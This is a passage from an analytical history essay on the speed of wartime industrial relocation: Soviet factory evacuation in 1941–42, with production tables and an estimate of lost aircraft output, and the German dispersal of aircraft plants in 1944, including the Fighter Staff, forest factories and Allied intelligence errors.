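How soon an evacuated plant produced again depended heavily on whether it moved into a working factory. Plant No. 23 from Leningrad joined plant No. 153 in Novosibirsk, which was already building fighters. According to the blog VVS Air War, No. 23 began to leave on 9 July and the combined plant was making LaGG-3 fighters before the summer was over. By contrast, a ball-bearing plant sent to Kuibyshev had to set up in stables, old storehouses and barracks. A photograph with the Stockholm brief shows evacuated machines that workers had installed before the factory had walls.

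Electric power was another constraint. Kuibyshev was lucky to have a power station already under construction at Bezymyanka, begun in 1938 to supply the builders of a dam. When the government stopped work on the dam, it assigned the station to the new factories and raised its planned capacity from 100,000 to 150,000 kilowatts. The station began operating on 18 October 1941, ten days after the order to move plant No. 1. Few receiving sites had anything like it. The evacuated plants' demand for power and transport contributed to the economic crisis of 1942, which Harrison thinks was in many ways deeper than that of the first months after the invasion.

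Confusion on the railways usually caused delays, though not always. An engineering plant from Kiev was on its way to Orenburg when officials decided to leave it in Kuibyshev because the line was congested. It merged with a military engineering works there and delivered its first products in December.

Machines were of little use if the rest of the factory could not keep up. In the spring of 1942, No. 153 gave the honorary title "thousander" to workers who did at least ten times the required work in a shift. Mukhin found that three of these men in one workshop had stood idle for 16, 25 and 35 days between April and June, and blamed poor management.

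### Reports of restarts within weeks

Foreign newspapers carried much more impressive stories. *Soviet Industry* (1941), published in New Zealand's Evening Post on 31 October, quoted a correspondent in Kuibyshev who said that a large plant had left Kiev within three days of the order, then exceeded its August plan by 7 percent and nearly doubled its Kiev output in September. The article also described a Leningrad factory that was loaded onto trains in August and was back in full production three weeks later. A thousand others had supposedly done equally well.

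The Kiev story is possible, because this plant brought only 600 workers and specialists, compared with the 6,695 people who came with plant No. 18, and it left in the summer, before the railways were at their worst. But beating its plan is weak evidence that the plant resumed production quickly, since planners may have lowered the target to allow for the move.

The Leningrad story is less likely, and the correspondent does not claim to have visited that factory. The last trains of the Kirov diesel shop may have needed up to three weeks just to reach Sverdlovsk. According to the report, the Leningrad factory was working with a small local plant, so some of the production may have come from the local plant, as at Chelyabinsk.

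The article's claim of a thousand equal successes is not credible, because when it appeared the Kharkov and Moscow tank plants were still more than five weeks away from producing their first tanks after the move. Ermolov cites an internal report of 10 December from Gosplan, the state planning agency, on the recovery of evacuated enterprises, and the published extracts describe disorganisation and chaos.

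The following August a deputy commissar named Yakovlev said that aircraft production had not stopped for a single day, according to the Evening Post's *Growing Daily* (1942). This may well be true of the industry as a whole, since some factories were always working while others travelled, but it can't have been true of every plant.

VVS Air War repeats a similar claim, that workers often rolled out their first aircraft from a roofless factory two weeks after arriving. This may be consistent with the archives, because it counts from arrival, which came much later than the order to move. If the last of plant No. 18's equipment had arrived on 26 November, the plant's first Il-2 would have appeared two weeks after arrival but 62 days after the order. The 62 days are the relevant figure for how long a country must do without a factory.

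Factory records can also overstate output. Mukhin reports that aircraft plants sometimes counted planes as finished when they lacked parts, had not passed their tests or had not been accepted by the military.

### Workers and living conditions

Prisoners did much of the construction that prepared Kuibyshev for the evacuated plants. The NKVD, the security police, set up a complex of camps called Bezymyanlag there in September 1940 to supply labour for the aircraft plants. About 70,000 to 80,000 prisoners worked on the power station, in conditions that a history by Russia's electricity grid operator calls inhuman. The city had 429,000 inhabitants before the evacuation, or about five or six for each of these prisoners.

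The factories were badly short of workers. Mukhin gives figures for about twenty aircraft plants, most of which brought only around a third of their staff, including 30.3 percent at No. 1 and 33.5 percent at No. 18. By March 1942 most of them had replaced the missing workers, largely with people who had never worked in a similar factory. No. 18 had 19,023 workers and trainees, of whom 5,009 belonged to labour columns (units of conscripted workers) and 2,450 were apprentices, students or trade-school pupils.

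In January 1942 officials calculated that the aircraft industry would need another 104,390 people that quarter. They expected 40,200 from trade schools and 21,540 from short courses at the factories. They listed the remaining 42,650 under "other", which Mukhin takes to mean that managers had to find them wherever they could.

Some of the recruits came from Central Asia and the Caucasus and spoke no Russian. A foreman at No. 18 described a group of seven who arrived at the end of December and learned through an interpreter. By his account, they were working confidently by 15 January and meeting their quotas by the end of the month. That is plausible for simple, repetitive jobs, but a month of training would not have produced a replacement for a toolmaker who had stayed behind in Voronezh.

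Housing was often miserable. In spring many of the new dugouts at Nizhny Tagil flooded, and some of the tank workers ran away. Two aircraft plants sent to the same city had to spread 8,170 employees over places up to 35 kilometres from work. Housing was better at plant No. 153 in Novosibirsk because it already had its own settlement. No family evacuated to that plant had to live in a dugout, but trainees slept in unheated barracks, some without bedding.

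Food ran short as well. In January 1942 workers at No. 1 received only about half the bread and baked goods their ration cards entitled them to. At No. 24, the engine plant next door, workers received nothing on their cards in January and February. The canteen at No. 18 had no plates or spoons. Boys barely sixteen years old, sent from trade schools, collected their one hot meal a day in tins and broken crockery, or in their caps if they had nothing else. Many ran home to their parents, who sent many complaints to the regional party committee.

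Workers kept leaving long after the machines were running. 519 people deserted Plant No. 153 between June and September 1942, and 957 between March and May 1943. Across the aircraft industry, 107,200 people left their jobs in 1943, about a quarter of the workforce. Mukhin considers bad housing the main reason.

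## How much output did the Soviet Union lose, and how much of it to the move?

Soviet factories made half as many aircraft a month in the last quarter of 1941 as they had in the summer, and they did not regain the summer rate until the third quarter of 1942. On a rough estimate, the move reduced output by 2,500 to 5,100 aircraft, or one to two and a half months of production. Total tank output kept rising through the winter of 1941–42, while ammunition output did not reach its low point until early 1942.

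### Output from mid-1941 to the end of 1942

Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, gives average monthly output for each quarter.

| Monthly average | Aircraft | All tanks | Heavy and medium tanks | Shells, bombs and mortar rounds (millions) | Cartridges (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 1941 | 993 | 455 | 365 | 5.3 | 346 |
| July–September 1941 | 2,200 | 660 | 477 | 9.9 | 510 |
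| October–December 1941 | 1,059 | 732 | 384 | 8.7 | 284 |
| January–March 1942 | 1,247 | 1,561 | 715 | 6.3 | 243 |
| April–June 1942 | 2,001 | 2,112 | 1,084 | 8.7 | 333 |
| July–September 1942 | 2,463 | 2,366 | 1,549 | 13.7 | 395 |
| October–December 1942 | 2,768 | 2,200 | 1,688 | 14.7 | 400 |

The first aircraft figure is an average for the whole first half of 1941.

Aircraft production fell more suddenly than the quarterly averages show. Factories made 627 aircraft in November and 600 in December, which leaves about 1,950 of the quarter's total for October. The collapse therefore came within weeks of the orders to move the big Moscow and Voronezh plants. December was the year's lowest month. Output was above its pre-invasion rate again in the first quarter of 1942, though the quarterly figures don't show in which month it passed that rate.

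Tank output is harder to judge because the mix changed. Between the third and fourth quarters of 1941, production of heavy and medium tanks (KVs and T-34s) fell by a fifth, but the total rose because production of light tanks almost doubled, from 184 to 348 a month. Heavy and medium tank production was still slightly above its April to June rate.

Ammunition output followed a different pattern. Shell output was lowest in the first quarter of 1942, though still above the pre-invasion rate. According to Harrison, factories made only 20–30 percent of the planned number of shells in the first ten days of January. Cartridge output fell to less than half its summer 1941 rate and did not pass its pre-invasion level until the third quarter of 1942. Anti-aircraft gun output fell furthest, from 911 a month in the summer of 1941 to 201 a month in the last quarter of that year.

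Coal, electricity and iron output did not recover at all in 1942. The next table combines 1940 output from *Soviet Industrial Output* (Marxists Internet Archive, 2000), a copy of official statistics, with annual index numbers from *Total Output and the Productivity of Labour in Soviet Industry, 1940-1945* (Harrison, 1989). The half-year figures are approximate and assume that coal and electricity output fell by a third between the two halves of 1941, and pig iron output by half.

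| Monthly average | 1940 | January–June 1941 | July–December 1941 | 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (million tonnes) | 13.8 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Pig iron (million tonnes) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Output of crude steel and ordinary rolled steel broadly followed that of pig iron. In 1942, output of high-grade rolled steel, the kind most needed for weapons, was still 6 percent above its 1940 level. The official index for the whole iron and steel industry, which includes both ordinary and high-grade rolled steel, was at 62 percent of its 1940 level.

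### The official figures and Harrison's index

According to an official report, industrial output at the end of 1941 was half its pre-war level, but the official annual index puts output for 1941 as a whole only 2 percent below 1940. The two figures are compatible because output was strong in the first months of the year. If it averaged half the 1940 level in the last quarter, it must have averaged about 114 percent of that level over the first nine months.

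Harrison's index also falls by only 3 percent in 1941. It too is annual, so it cannot be used to test the claim about the end of the year. The main disagreement is about 1942.

| 1940 = 100 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 98 | 77 | 90 | 104 |
| Index by the economist Raymond Powell | 93 | 63 | 70 | 78 |
| Harrison, all industry | 97 | 89 | 106 | 120 |
| Harrison, munitions only | 159 | 317 | 393 | 435 |
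| Harrison, civilian industry only | 85 | 46 | 50 | 59 |

Harrison starts from the official indices for nine branches of industry and keeps all but the one for machine building and metalworking, which included weapons. Munitions made up about three-fifths of that branch's output in 1940 and grew at least fourfold by 1944, which alone would have raised the branch's index from 100 to 240. The official figure was 158, which is possible only if civilian machine building was negative.

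*The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945* (Harrison 1990) explains that the official munitions index understated output because it tracked spending rather than quantities. Weapons were getting cheaper to make, so each rouble bought more of them. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison 2009) reports that by 1943 a typical weapon cost three-fifths of what it had in 1940. Dividing the official index for 1943, 224, by 0.6 to correct for this gives 373, close to Harrison's own figure of 393.

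Harrison replaces the rejected branch with two new series, one for munitions and one for civilian machinery. For munitions, he multiplies the number of each weapon produced by its 1941 price. The civilian series covers 15 products, but only machine tools, lorries and tractors have figures for most of the war years, so he estimates the other twelve from their output in 1940 and 1945.

He then combines the branches in proportion to their size in 1940, using employment for the civilian ones. Munitions get a weight of 16.1 percent and civilian industry the other 83.9 percent. For 1942 the sum is:

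0.161 × 316.5 + 0.839 × 45.7 ≈ 89

This total depends heavily on the weight given to munitions. A weight of 10 percent would give 73, below the official figure, while 20 percent would give 100, or no fall. The separate munitions and civilian series are therefore much safer to use than the total, as Harrison says. In *Soviet Munitions Output*, the data note for his munitions index, he also recommends his 1996 book *Accounting for War*, which draws on records that were still secret when he built the index.

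### What caused the fall

The Germans captured territory and plants while other plants were on trains or waiting for workers to reassemble them. At the same time, metal, power and transport ran short. Civilian factories also switched to weapons, which raised munitions output and so hid some of the damage.

The effect of losing territory is easiest to measure across the whole economy. Harrison estimates that the Soviet Union fought the decisive battles of the war with at most two-thirds of its 1940 capital stock. The evacuation saved up to one-eighth of industrial assets. These shares are not strictly comparable, because the capital stock includes more than industry, but the country clearly lost much more than it moved. The loss cannot be converted into a number of aircraft or tanks, because much of the lost capital was in places such as mines and steelworks rather than weapons factories.

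There is no monthly record of how much capacity was in transit. The best substitute is the share of aircraft factories located in the east, which rose from 7 percent in 1940 to 77 percent in 1942.

Shortages are easier to document than their effect on weapons output. By the beginning of 1942 the railways were loading 36,000–37,000 wagons a day, a third of the pre-war number, and factories had almost stopped making ball bearings, cable and rolled non-ferrous metal. But the government gave arms plants priority for what remained, and their share of rolled steel rose from 13 percent in 1940 to 49 percent in 1942. If rolled steel output fell in line with the official iron and steel index, arms plants received more than twice as much of it in 1942 as in 1940.

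The evacuation also caused some of the shortages. In December 1941 aero-engine factories met only 24 percent of their plan, compared with 39 percent for aircraft. Engine plants had been moving too, so even an aircraft factory that had stayed put could be short of engines.

Converting civilian industry probably mattered most for ammunition, which had simple parts that many kinds of factory could make. In 1943 almost half of ammunition output by value still came from outside the ammunition commissariat, and two-fifths of the workers were outside the arms ministries altogether. But the gain from conversion cannot be separated from the gain from longer hours. The average industrial week rose from 48 hours before the invasion to 54 or 55 in 1942.

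### An estimate for aircraft

Aircraft allow the best estimate because both the monthly fall in output and the eastern share of factories are known. Suppose a share *s* of the industry's capacity is in transit and makes nothing, while the rest works as fast as shortages allow. If the absent factories had stayed and worked at the same rate as the others, they would have made *s*/(1 − *s*) times the actual output. For example, if 70 percent of capacity was in transit in November, the other 30 percent made the 627 aircraft, and the absent factories would have made another 627 × 0.7/0.3, or 1,463.

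If the number of factories stayed the same, the rise in the eastern share from 7 to 77 percent means that 70 percent of them moved, which is the high value for November and December. The low value is 50 percent, because new factories in the east and captured ones in the west would also have raised the eastern share. The other shares are assumptions. The October figure is small because the biggest plants had only just received their orders. The figure for early 1942 is based on the assumption that half the moved capacity was working again on average, since the Kuibyshev plants were delivering two or three months after they moved.

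| Period | Actual output | Fall from summer rate of 2,200 a month | Share in transit | Loss due to the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | 1,950 | 250 | 0–10% | 0–217 |
| November 1941 | 627 | 1,573 | 50–70% | 627–1,463 |
| December 1941 | 600 | 1,600 | 50–70% | 600–1,400 |
| January–March 1942 | 3,741 | 2,859 | 25–35% | 1,247–2,014 |
| April–June 1942 | 6,003 | 597 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 12,921 | 6,879 | | 2,474–5,094 |

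On these assumptions, the move accounts for about a third to three-quarters of the fall. The loss equals 1.1 to 2.3 months of the whole industry's output at the summer rate, or 2.2 to 3.3 months of the output of the factories that moved. The estimate for the Kharkov tank plant was 3.3 months.

The high case is close to the most that the figures allow. If more than about 72 percent of capacity had been in transit in November, the formula would imply that the industry could have exceeded its summer rate during the worst supply crisis of the war. The low case implies that the factories still working had slowed to little more than half their summer rate. That is possible given how few engines were arriving, but if the move caused the engine shortage, the low case understates the output lost to the move.

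The weakest part of the estimate is the count of factories, because it gives small and large factories equal weight and the official definition of "east" is unclear. Harrison describes the 77 percent as east of the Urals, but Kuibyshev, which received some of the largest plants, is west of them.

The summer rate may also be too high a baseline. On the morning of the invasion, according to Kostyrchenko, the leaders of the aircraft industry asked every factory for proposals to speed up production, and the early gains came partly from spare capacity and longer hours. Measured against the average for the first half of 1941, the shortfall from all causes was only about 760 aircraft for November and December combined.

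The estimate also assumes that the factories could have stayed where they were. With hindsight, those in Moscow could have, because the Germans never took the city. The Germans would have captured the aircraft plants at Zaporozhye and Taganrog, so moving them sacrificed only the output they might have produced before the Germans arrived. Anything they produced in the east after that date was a gain.

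### How much did the evacuated plants add to the recovery?

Marshal Zhukov later wrote that evacuating and restoring industry had mattered as much to the country's fate as the greatest battles of the war. Harrison broadly agrees, because he thinks it made the Soviet Union's military survival possible. But the share of the 1942 recovery that came from evacuated machines varied greatly by weapon.

The evidence that evacuated plants contributed to output is strongest for aircraft. Only 7 percent of the industry's factories were in the east before the war, so it could hardly have made 2,463 aircraft a month by the third quarter of 1942 without the plants that had moved. Some of those plants, however, moved into buildings whose construction had begun before the invasion, as at Kuibyshev. The evacuated machine tools would also have been hard to replace, because output of new ones fell by two-fifths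 from the first half of 1941 to the second.

The factories that took in evacuated tank plants, such as the one at Chelyabinsk, supplied much of the capacity themselves, so credit for tank output is more evenly divided between the two. Converted civilian works probably deserve more credit for ammunition than for aircraft or tanks.

Much of the growth came from higher output per worker rather than additional plant. By Harrison's figures, employment in the specialised arms industry rose by half between 1940 and 1942, from 1.6 to 2.4 million, while munitions output more than tripled, so output per worker roughly doubled. Longer hours contributed, but the main reason was that factories switched from small batches to long runs of the same weapon. Both evacuated and local plants could do this, so the number of machines moved would explain only part of the recovery.

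Harrison reports that some factories evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. In early 1942 the aircraft industry had 215,000 unfilled jobs, twice the number of workers officials had calculated it would need that quarter.

Historians also disagree about whether better management could have saved more. In 1985 three Leningrad historians, Likhomanov, Pozina and Finogenov, blamed excessive central control for late decisions and avoidable losses. Harrison doubts this, because the delays could equally have come from a shortage of wagons and labour that no administrator could have fixed quickly. He points out that the second evacuation, in 1942, was similarly disorderly even though officials by then knew what an evacuation required. His argument is persuasive for the process as a whole, but weaker for the Kirov Works' tank shops, which were still in Leningrad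 when the Germans cut the railway seven weeks after the first order.

### The collapse of civilian output

Weapons production recovered, but civilian industry in 1942 produced only 46 percent of its 1940 output. Output of building materials fell to 26 percent of the 1940 level while hundreds of thousands of evacuees needed housing, and factories made 3,500 tractors, down from 31,600.

Lost territory explains only part of the fall in civilian industrial output. The Soviet government still controlled about two-thirds of the pre-war population in 1942, so output per remaining person had fallen by roughly 30 percent. Much of the rest of the fall came from converting factories to war production and giving weapons priority. The evacuation also contributed, but Harrison does not estimate its share, and the published figures are too coarse to calculate it.

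Harrison rejects the idea that moving industry during the war took fewer resources than spreading it out beforehand would have, even though people worked in 1941 with an urgency that no peacetime government could have demanded. The evacuated factories needed so much from the eastern regions that arms production itself was in danger of stopping. He believes that counting all the resources used to overcome that crisis would show that the delay was a heavy drain on the economy.

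Ordinary people bore most of that loss. Farm output fell to about a third of its 1940 level in 1942, and total consumption roughly halved. Gross investment was zero that year, so the country was not replacing the machines and buildings it wore out. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely on an average day in 1942, many of them in besieged Leningrad or in labour camps, where one prisoner in five died.

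## How fast did Germany scatter aircraft production above ground in 1944?

German firms split their main airframe plants among roughly 300 sites, and seem to have done most of it in about two months. But the order came only in late February 1944, more than two years after the first big manufacturer decided to move and more than a year after officials finished a plan for the whole industry.

### Why the order came so late

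Before the war, Germany had built its new aircraft plants in open country as a precaution. The Air Ministry normally limited each building to about 7,000 square metres, so a plant consisted of several buildings spread over 12 to 16 hectares. This layout helped protect plants against a few bombs, but much less against hundreds of bombers.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) gives the fullest account of what followed. The investigators warn that every senior official they questioned tried to blame somebody else. Stories about who opposed dispersal therefore need some caution.

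Focke-Wulf moved first. The British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941 convinced Kurt Tank, the head of the company, to move production east, out of range of bombers based in Britain, and divide it among Marienburg in East Prussia, Posen in occupied Poland, and Cottbus and Sorau, south-east of Berlin. Horace Gilbert, an economist who worked on the Survey, dates the decision to late 1941 (Gilbert, in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946)). The move protected Focke-Wulf for about two years. American bombers wrecked the Marienburg plant on 9 October 1943, and by the end of May 1944 they had attacked all four places.

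In April 1942, after another British raid, the Air Ministry told aircraft firms to spread their stocks of materials among neighbouring towns. That year it also completed a study of how to disperse the entire industry, but nobody carried out the plan. The High Command disliked it because it was defensive, and industrialists thought, with some reason, that dispersal would be inefficient and costly. Frydag, head of the industry's airframe committee, estimated that even the pre-war practice of using separate buildings had cut efficiency by 20–25 percent.

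Germany's leaders also expected to win soon. In October 1940 Hitler thought the war in the west was over, and a year later he thought the war in the east was won, so the air force asked for few aircraft. Erhard Milch, the field marshal in charge of aircraft procurement, told interrogators that in 1942 Göring wanted only 360 fighters a month. The air force's chief of staff supposedly added that he would not know what to do with more. Milch had an obvious interest in telling this story, but the official programme of March 1942 supports it, with targets that never rose above 465 single-engined fighters a month. The industry could lose a good deal of capacity and still meet such low targets, so protecting it can't have seemed urgent.

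Others thought distance would protect them. Willy Messerschmitt believed until 1943 that his main plants at Augsburg and Regensburg were out of range, and many Germans thought American bombers would not dare to fly so far into the country. The Americans began bombing Germany in January 1943, stepped up their attacks in July and hit Regensburg on 17 August. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, Messerschmitt's company then began dispersing all its major plants. In the same month somebody, probably Hitler, ordered V-weapon production underground, but there was still no general order for aircraft.

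On 14 October 1943, American bombers made a second heavy raid on the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt. Gilbert reports that Göring called an emergency meeting the next morning and demanded to know why nobody had dispersed the industry. He calmed down when someone reminded him that he had promised the Luftwaffe would prevent such raids. The ball-bearing firms began dispersing at once, but the aircraft firms had to wait another four months.

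Those four months may have been the most damaging part of the delay. The Americans had lost 60 bombers over Schweinfurt and could not return to distant targets until they had fighters with enough range to escort them. In November and December they dropped only about 700 tons of bombs on the aircraft industry. The industry had 128 days between Göring's meeting and the start of the great February raids, about twice as long as it later needed to scatter the airframe plants. But it might not have moved as fast in the autumn, because it received emergency powers only after those raids.

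The general order came after the raids of 24 February 1944, just over six months after the first one on Regensburg.

### The Fighter Staff

Speer, the armaments minister, set up the Fighter Staff by decree on 1 March. Milch had asked him for help because the Air Ministry could not get enough raw materials, and months of weekly meetings between their staffs had achieved nothing. Milch expected to run the new body, but within days Otto Saur, an official in Speer's ministry who saw Hitler daily, took over.

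Records published by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which tried Milch after the war, describe the Fighter Staff as a group of industrial experts and officials responsible for labour, transport, power, raw materials and repairs. The group met almost every day. Its tasks were to repair bombed plants quickly, disperse the industry and build underground factories. Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *The Jägerstab*, a page on a German memorial site, adds that the SS was also represented and supplied the Fighter Staff with concentration-camp prisoners and Hungarian Jews as forced labour.

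A firm that needed wagons, steel or workers could now appeal to one body backed by Hitler. On 1 August, Speer extended the system to other weapons and renamed the body the Armaments Staff.

### From 27 plants to about 300 sites

Saur said he had planned to split the 27 main airframe plants into 729 small ones. The Bombing Survey found that firms had moved production into only about 300 by the end of the war. It also counted engine plants, some of which had resulted from earlier moves.

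| | Plants before | Sites after | Sites per plant | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes, Saur's programme | 27 | 729 | 27 | Planned |
| Airframes, Gilbert | 27 | 329 | 12 | March–April 1944 |
| Airframes, Bombing Survey | 27 | About 300 | 11 | By the end of the war |
| Engines, Bombing Survey | 51 | 249 | 5 | April–August 1944 |

The small difference between 329 and about 300 may be because Gilbert counted sites that firms had been given but never used, or because firms gave some up before the war ended. If his dates are right, nearly all the scattering happened in March and April, at more than five sites a day.

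The figure of 729 is a less reliable guide to what was possible. Saur also claimed to have cut the number of aircraft models from 45 to nine between February and September 1944, but the Survey found that the records did not support this claim. His programme would have required far more supervisors and toolmakers than Germany had. The army had taken many skilled men, and efforts to get toolmakers back from the forces failed. Within a few months, industrialists were demanding underground space to bring their operations together again.

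Firms had to find their own sites, with help from the Air Ministry and its shelved 1942 plan. This was fairly easy in the emergency because officials could commandeer buildings. The firms took over textile mills, car barns and other places, some a few kilometres from the parent plant and others several hundred. They normally ran these sites as branches instead of handing the work to subcontractors.

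These sites were smaller than the plants they replaced, but they were still large. In October 1944 the airframe companies had about 356,000 workers across their parent plants and dispersal sites. If there were about 330 locations in all, they averaged roughly 1,100 workers each.

Engine production took longer to scatter, at fewer than two sites a day. This is unsurprising, because an engine plant needed many precision machine tools and test stands with elaborate instruments. An airframe plant had relatively few machine tools. Its most important equipment was its jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly. German jigs were mostly steel sections bolted together and not permanently fixed to the floor.

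None of these counts shows when the new sites began producing. Recovery times are available for three of the bombed companies' plants. For the 1944 raids, these are close to the time to recovery as defined earlier, because the dispersal order came in the same week as the raids.

| Plant | Raid | Time until full or scheduled production |
|---|---|---|
| Messerschmitt, Regensburg | 17 August 1943 | 5 months |
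| Messerschmitt, Regensburg | 22 and 25 February 1944 | 4 months |
| Messerschmitt, Augsburg | 25 February 1944 | Just over 1 month |
| Gothaer Waggonfabrik, Gotha | 24 February 1944 | Just over 2 months |

Regensburg is the most informative case because it was bombed both before and after Messerschmitt began to disperse. The later raids, in February, were much heavier, but the plants recovered a month sooner. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits dispersal with greatly reducing the effect of the bombs. But a one-month difference at one company is weak evidence, especially because the Fighter Staff was available to help only with the second recovery. The recovery times also combine repairs to old buildings with the move to new ones.

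### How output continued during a move

Factories cannot use machines while moving them, yet German output of single-engined fighters rose during 1944. According to the Survey and *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, a later chapter of the American official history, German firms produced 1,315 in January, 1,016 in February and 2,177 in June. They delivered 3,031 in September.

The most important reason was slack capacity. Most aircraft plants had worked a single shift until 1944, and the Bombing Survey estimated their spare capacity at 100 percent or more. In theory, Germany could have lost half its aircraft plants and built as many aircraft as before by running the rest on two shifts. The Survey thought that the plants Germany had in 1941, if left undisturbed, could probably have produced all the aircraft built in the peak months of 1944.

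Several firms also built the same aircraft with matching tools. The designer of each aircraft kept a master jig, and the other plants checked their jigs against it so that a tail made by one company would fit a fuselage made by another. In May 1944, bombers hit Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies, a plant at Posen. The committee for that aircraft sent Focke-Wulf identical tails from the reserves of two other manufacturers, Arado and Fieseler, while Focke-Wulf set up the Posen work at dispersed sites.

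A firm about to move could usually prepare by working extra shifts and building up a stock of parts. Suppose a wing shop normally makes 100 wings a month and needs a month to move. If it can make 150 a month by adding a second shift, in two months it will have 100 spare wings, enough to supply the assembly line during the move. A few firms did even better because they had spare machines or jigs, which they could set up at the new site before stopping work at the old one.

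The workers usually moved too. The authorities could order both Germans and foreigners to go to the new sites, and the Survey thought this minimised the production lost to untrained labour. By contrast, most of the Soviet aircraft plants evacuated in 1941 had brought only about a third of their staff and had to train replacements for the rest.

Saur then raised everyone's working week from 50–60 hours to 72, and between March and September all aircraft plants operated seven days a week. Workers on these hours received a pound and a half of meat a week instead of half a pound, as well as cognac, cigarettes and chocolate. Hours rose by 20 to 44 percent, which could explain only part of the 66 percent rise in fighter output between January and June.

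Other measures were meant to keep supplies moving and frighten managers. Couriers rushed urgent materials to the plants, and teams waited in Berlin to travel to any factory that had been bombed. Saur put his own representatives in plants whose managers he distrusted. Some managers were arrested for missing their schedules, and the Fighter Staff threatened to send others to Dachau. By October, foreigners made up 36 percent of the airframe workforce, many of them forced to work there, and prisoners of war and Jews made up another 12 percent.

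The Survey does not regard the rise in fighter output as an extraordinary feat by Saur. The official programmes of August and October 1943 had already called for a steep increase, and firms had ordered the materials for it. When the autumn raids hit the final assembly lines, parts kept arriving and piled up. The Fighter Staff got these parts assembled, and output began to rise in March 1944 at the rate planned for January. Saur also moved effort from making parts to finishing aircraft, which raised early output but reduced later output. Because much of the increase came from work done before the plants moved, it doesn't show that moving them caused little disruption.

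Engines were a particular worry, because total engine production began to fall after April. The firms tried to keep a month's supply in reserve, which helped Junkers and Daimler-Benz through their moves. Germany was also replacing bombers with single-engined fighters, so it needed fewer engines per aircraft and felt the disruption later than it would have if it had kept building bombers.

### Factories in the forest

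The Bombing Survey considered factories hidden in woods to be in many ways Germany's most successful form of dispersal. Messerschmitt built more than a dozen, mainly to make the Me 262 jet fighter.

A typical forest plant stood at Horgau, beside the Autobahn about 11 kilometres west of Augsburg. It had 21 wooden buildings, seven of them barracks, totalling only about 2,300 square metres of floor space. Its 845 workers, in two shifts, assembled the wings, nose and tail sections of the Me 262. The wing assembly area was about 90 metres long and 15 metres wide, which suited a production line under trees. The roofs were painted green and the treetops met overhead, so the buildings could not be seen from the air. Another forest plant nearby did the final assembly, and pilots used the Autobahn as a runway.

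Such factories were quick to build because they were little more than sheds. Messerschmitt built one at Gauting in two months, as planned, for 700,000 Reichsmarks, whereas its underground plant at Kematen was still unfinished after ten. The Gauting factory had about 5,600 square metres of productive space and 1,200 workers. Fighters were small enough to assemble in a narrow building, the jigs were easy to move and the Autobahn was already there. But a shed offered no protection against bombs, and Gauting lost about 50 working hours a month because of air raids.

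The forest also suited only some of the work. Forges and heavy presses were hard to hide there, so the factories depended on deliveries from elsewhere. *Waldwerke* (2010), an article on a specialist aviation blog, describes how workers towed finished Me-109 fuselages without wings from one forest site through the centre of the town of Cham to its freight yard. Messerschmitt accepted such awkward routes to keep production hidden. Many workers at these sites were concentration-camp prisoners, some of whom lived in barracks beside the production line.

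It is unclear when the forest factories began to matter. The official American history describes Messerschmitt hiding small factories in woods after the Regensburg raid of August 1943, but the Survey says only a few were built and they were available only in the last months of the war. The official history may count simple workshops as well as purpose-built factories such as Horgau. The blog's claim that the Kuno forest plant near Leipheim made five Me 262s a day from late April 1944 is almost certainly wrong, because the engine was not ready for line production until June.

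### What the Allies saw

Photo interpreters noticed that the Germans were using the Autobahn as a runway, and Allied fighters destroyed many Me 262s parked half-hidden beside it. But according to the Bombing Survey, the Allies never discovered the exact location of any forest factory. Gilbert adds that they bombed none of them.

The claim that nobody had found the forest factories may be slightly too strong. *Waldwerke* reports that a raid on 18 November 1944 did minor damage to the Kuno plant, after which Messerschmitt set up a second one to the south. The Survey's own list of raids includes attacks on Messerschmitt jet plants at Leipheim and Schwäbisch Hall, and the company had forest factories near both places. The bombers could have been aiming at airfields or other visible targets there, so these raids don't contradict the claim.

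Before the general order, Allied intelligence on the main aircraft plants was so good that it amazed German officials when they learned of it. After the plants dispersed, analysts could seldom identify more than the main outlines of a company's network. The Survey later compared the analysts' estimates of monthly output with German records.

| Monthly average | All aircraft, Allied estimate | All aircraft, actual | Single-engined fighters, Allied estimate | Single-engined fighters, actual |
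|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1942 | 1,880 | 1,341 | 435 | 434 |
| January–June 1943 | 2,030 | 1,985 | 595 | 753 |
| July–December 1943 | 2,115 | 2,172 | 645 | 851 |
| January–June 1944 | 1,870 | 2,811 | 655 | 1,581 |

In the first half of 1944, Germany built 50 percent more aircraft than the Allies thought. Almost all of the error was in single-engined fighters, of which Germany built nearly two and a half times the estimate. Analysts were already underestimating fighters in 1943, but their total for that year was much more accurate, partly because they overestimated other types by a similar number.

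In the spring of 1944 the Allies announced that German fighter production in March had been below the rate of August 1942 and would fall further in April, according to TIME's *World Invasion Pitch*. But by Gilbert's account, production of single-engined fighters rose by 30 percent in March. That would put it at about 1,300, or three times the monthly average for the second half of 1942.

Hidden factories can explain only part of this mistake. The general order came two months into the half-year, and the Survey thought intelligence remained reasonably good for another month or two. A larger problem was that analysts judged production by the state of the buildings. Of the estimates the Survey checked, 80 percent of those for structural damage to airframe plants were good, but more than 60 percent of those for equipment damage were poor. Analysts could see that a roof had collapsed, but not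 that the machines underneath still worked or that another plant was running a second shift.

Even accurate observations could mislead them. One wartime assessment, quoted by History Commons, reported that Germany was so short of parts that it was taking stocks back from depots near the front to keep producing. Germany may well have been doing this, since Saur gave new aircraft priority over spares. But the factories also had a surplus of parts that had built up during the autumn raids, which they were about to turn into fighters.

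German officials may also have inflated their production records. *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead* mentions 26,000 "missing" fighters, and the only explanation it offers is that officials were trying to reassure their superiors. Frydag had repeatedly asked why the number of aircraft in service hardly changed while his factories delivered so many more. If some of the fighters existed only on paper, the Allied estimates were less wrong than they appear. Other possible explanations include heavy losses on the ground and a lack of spare parts.

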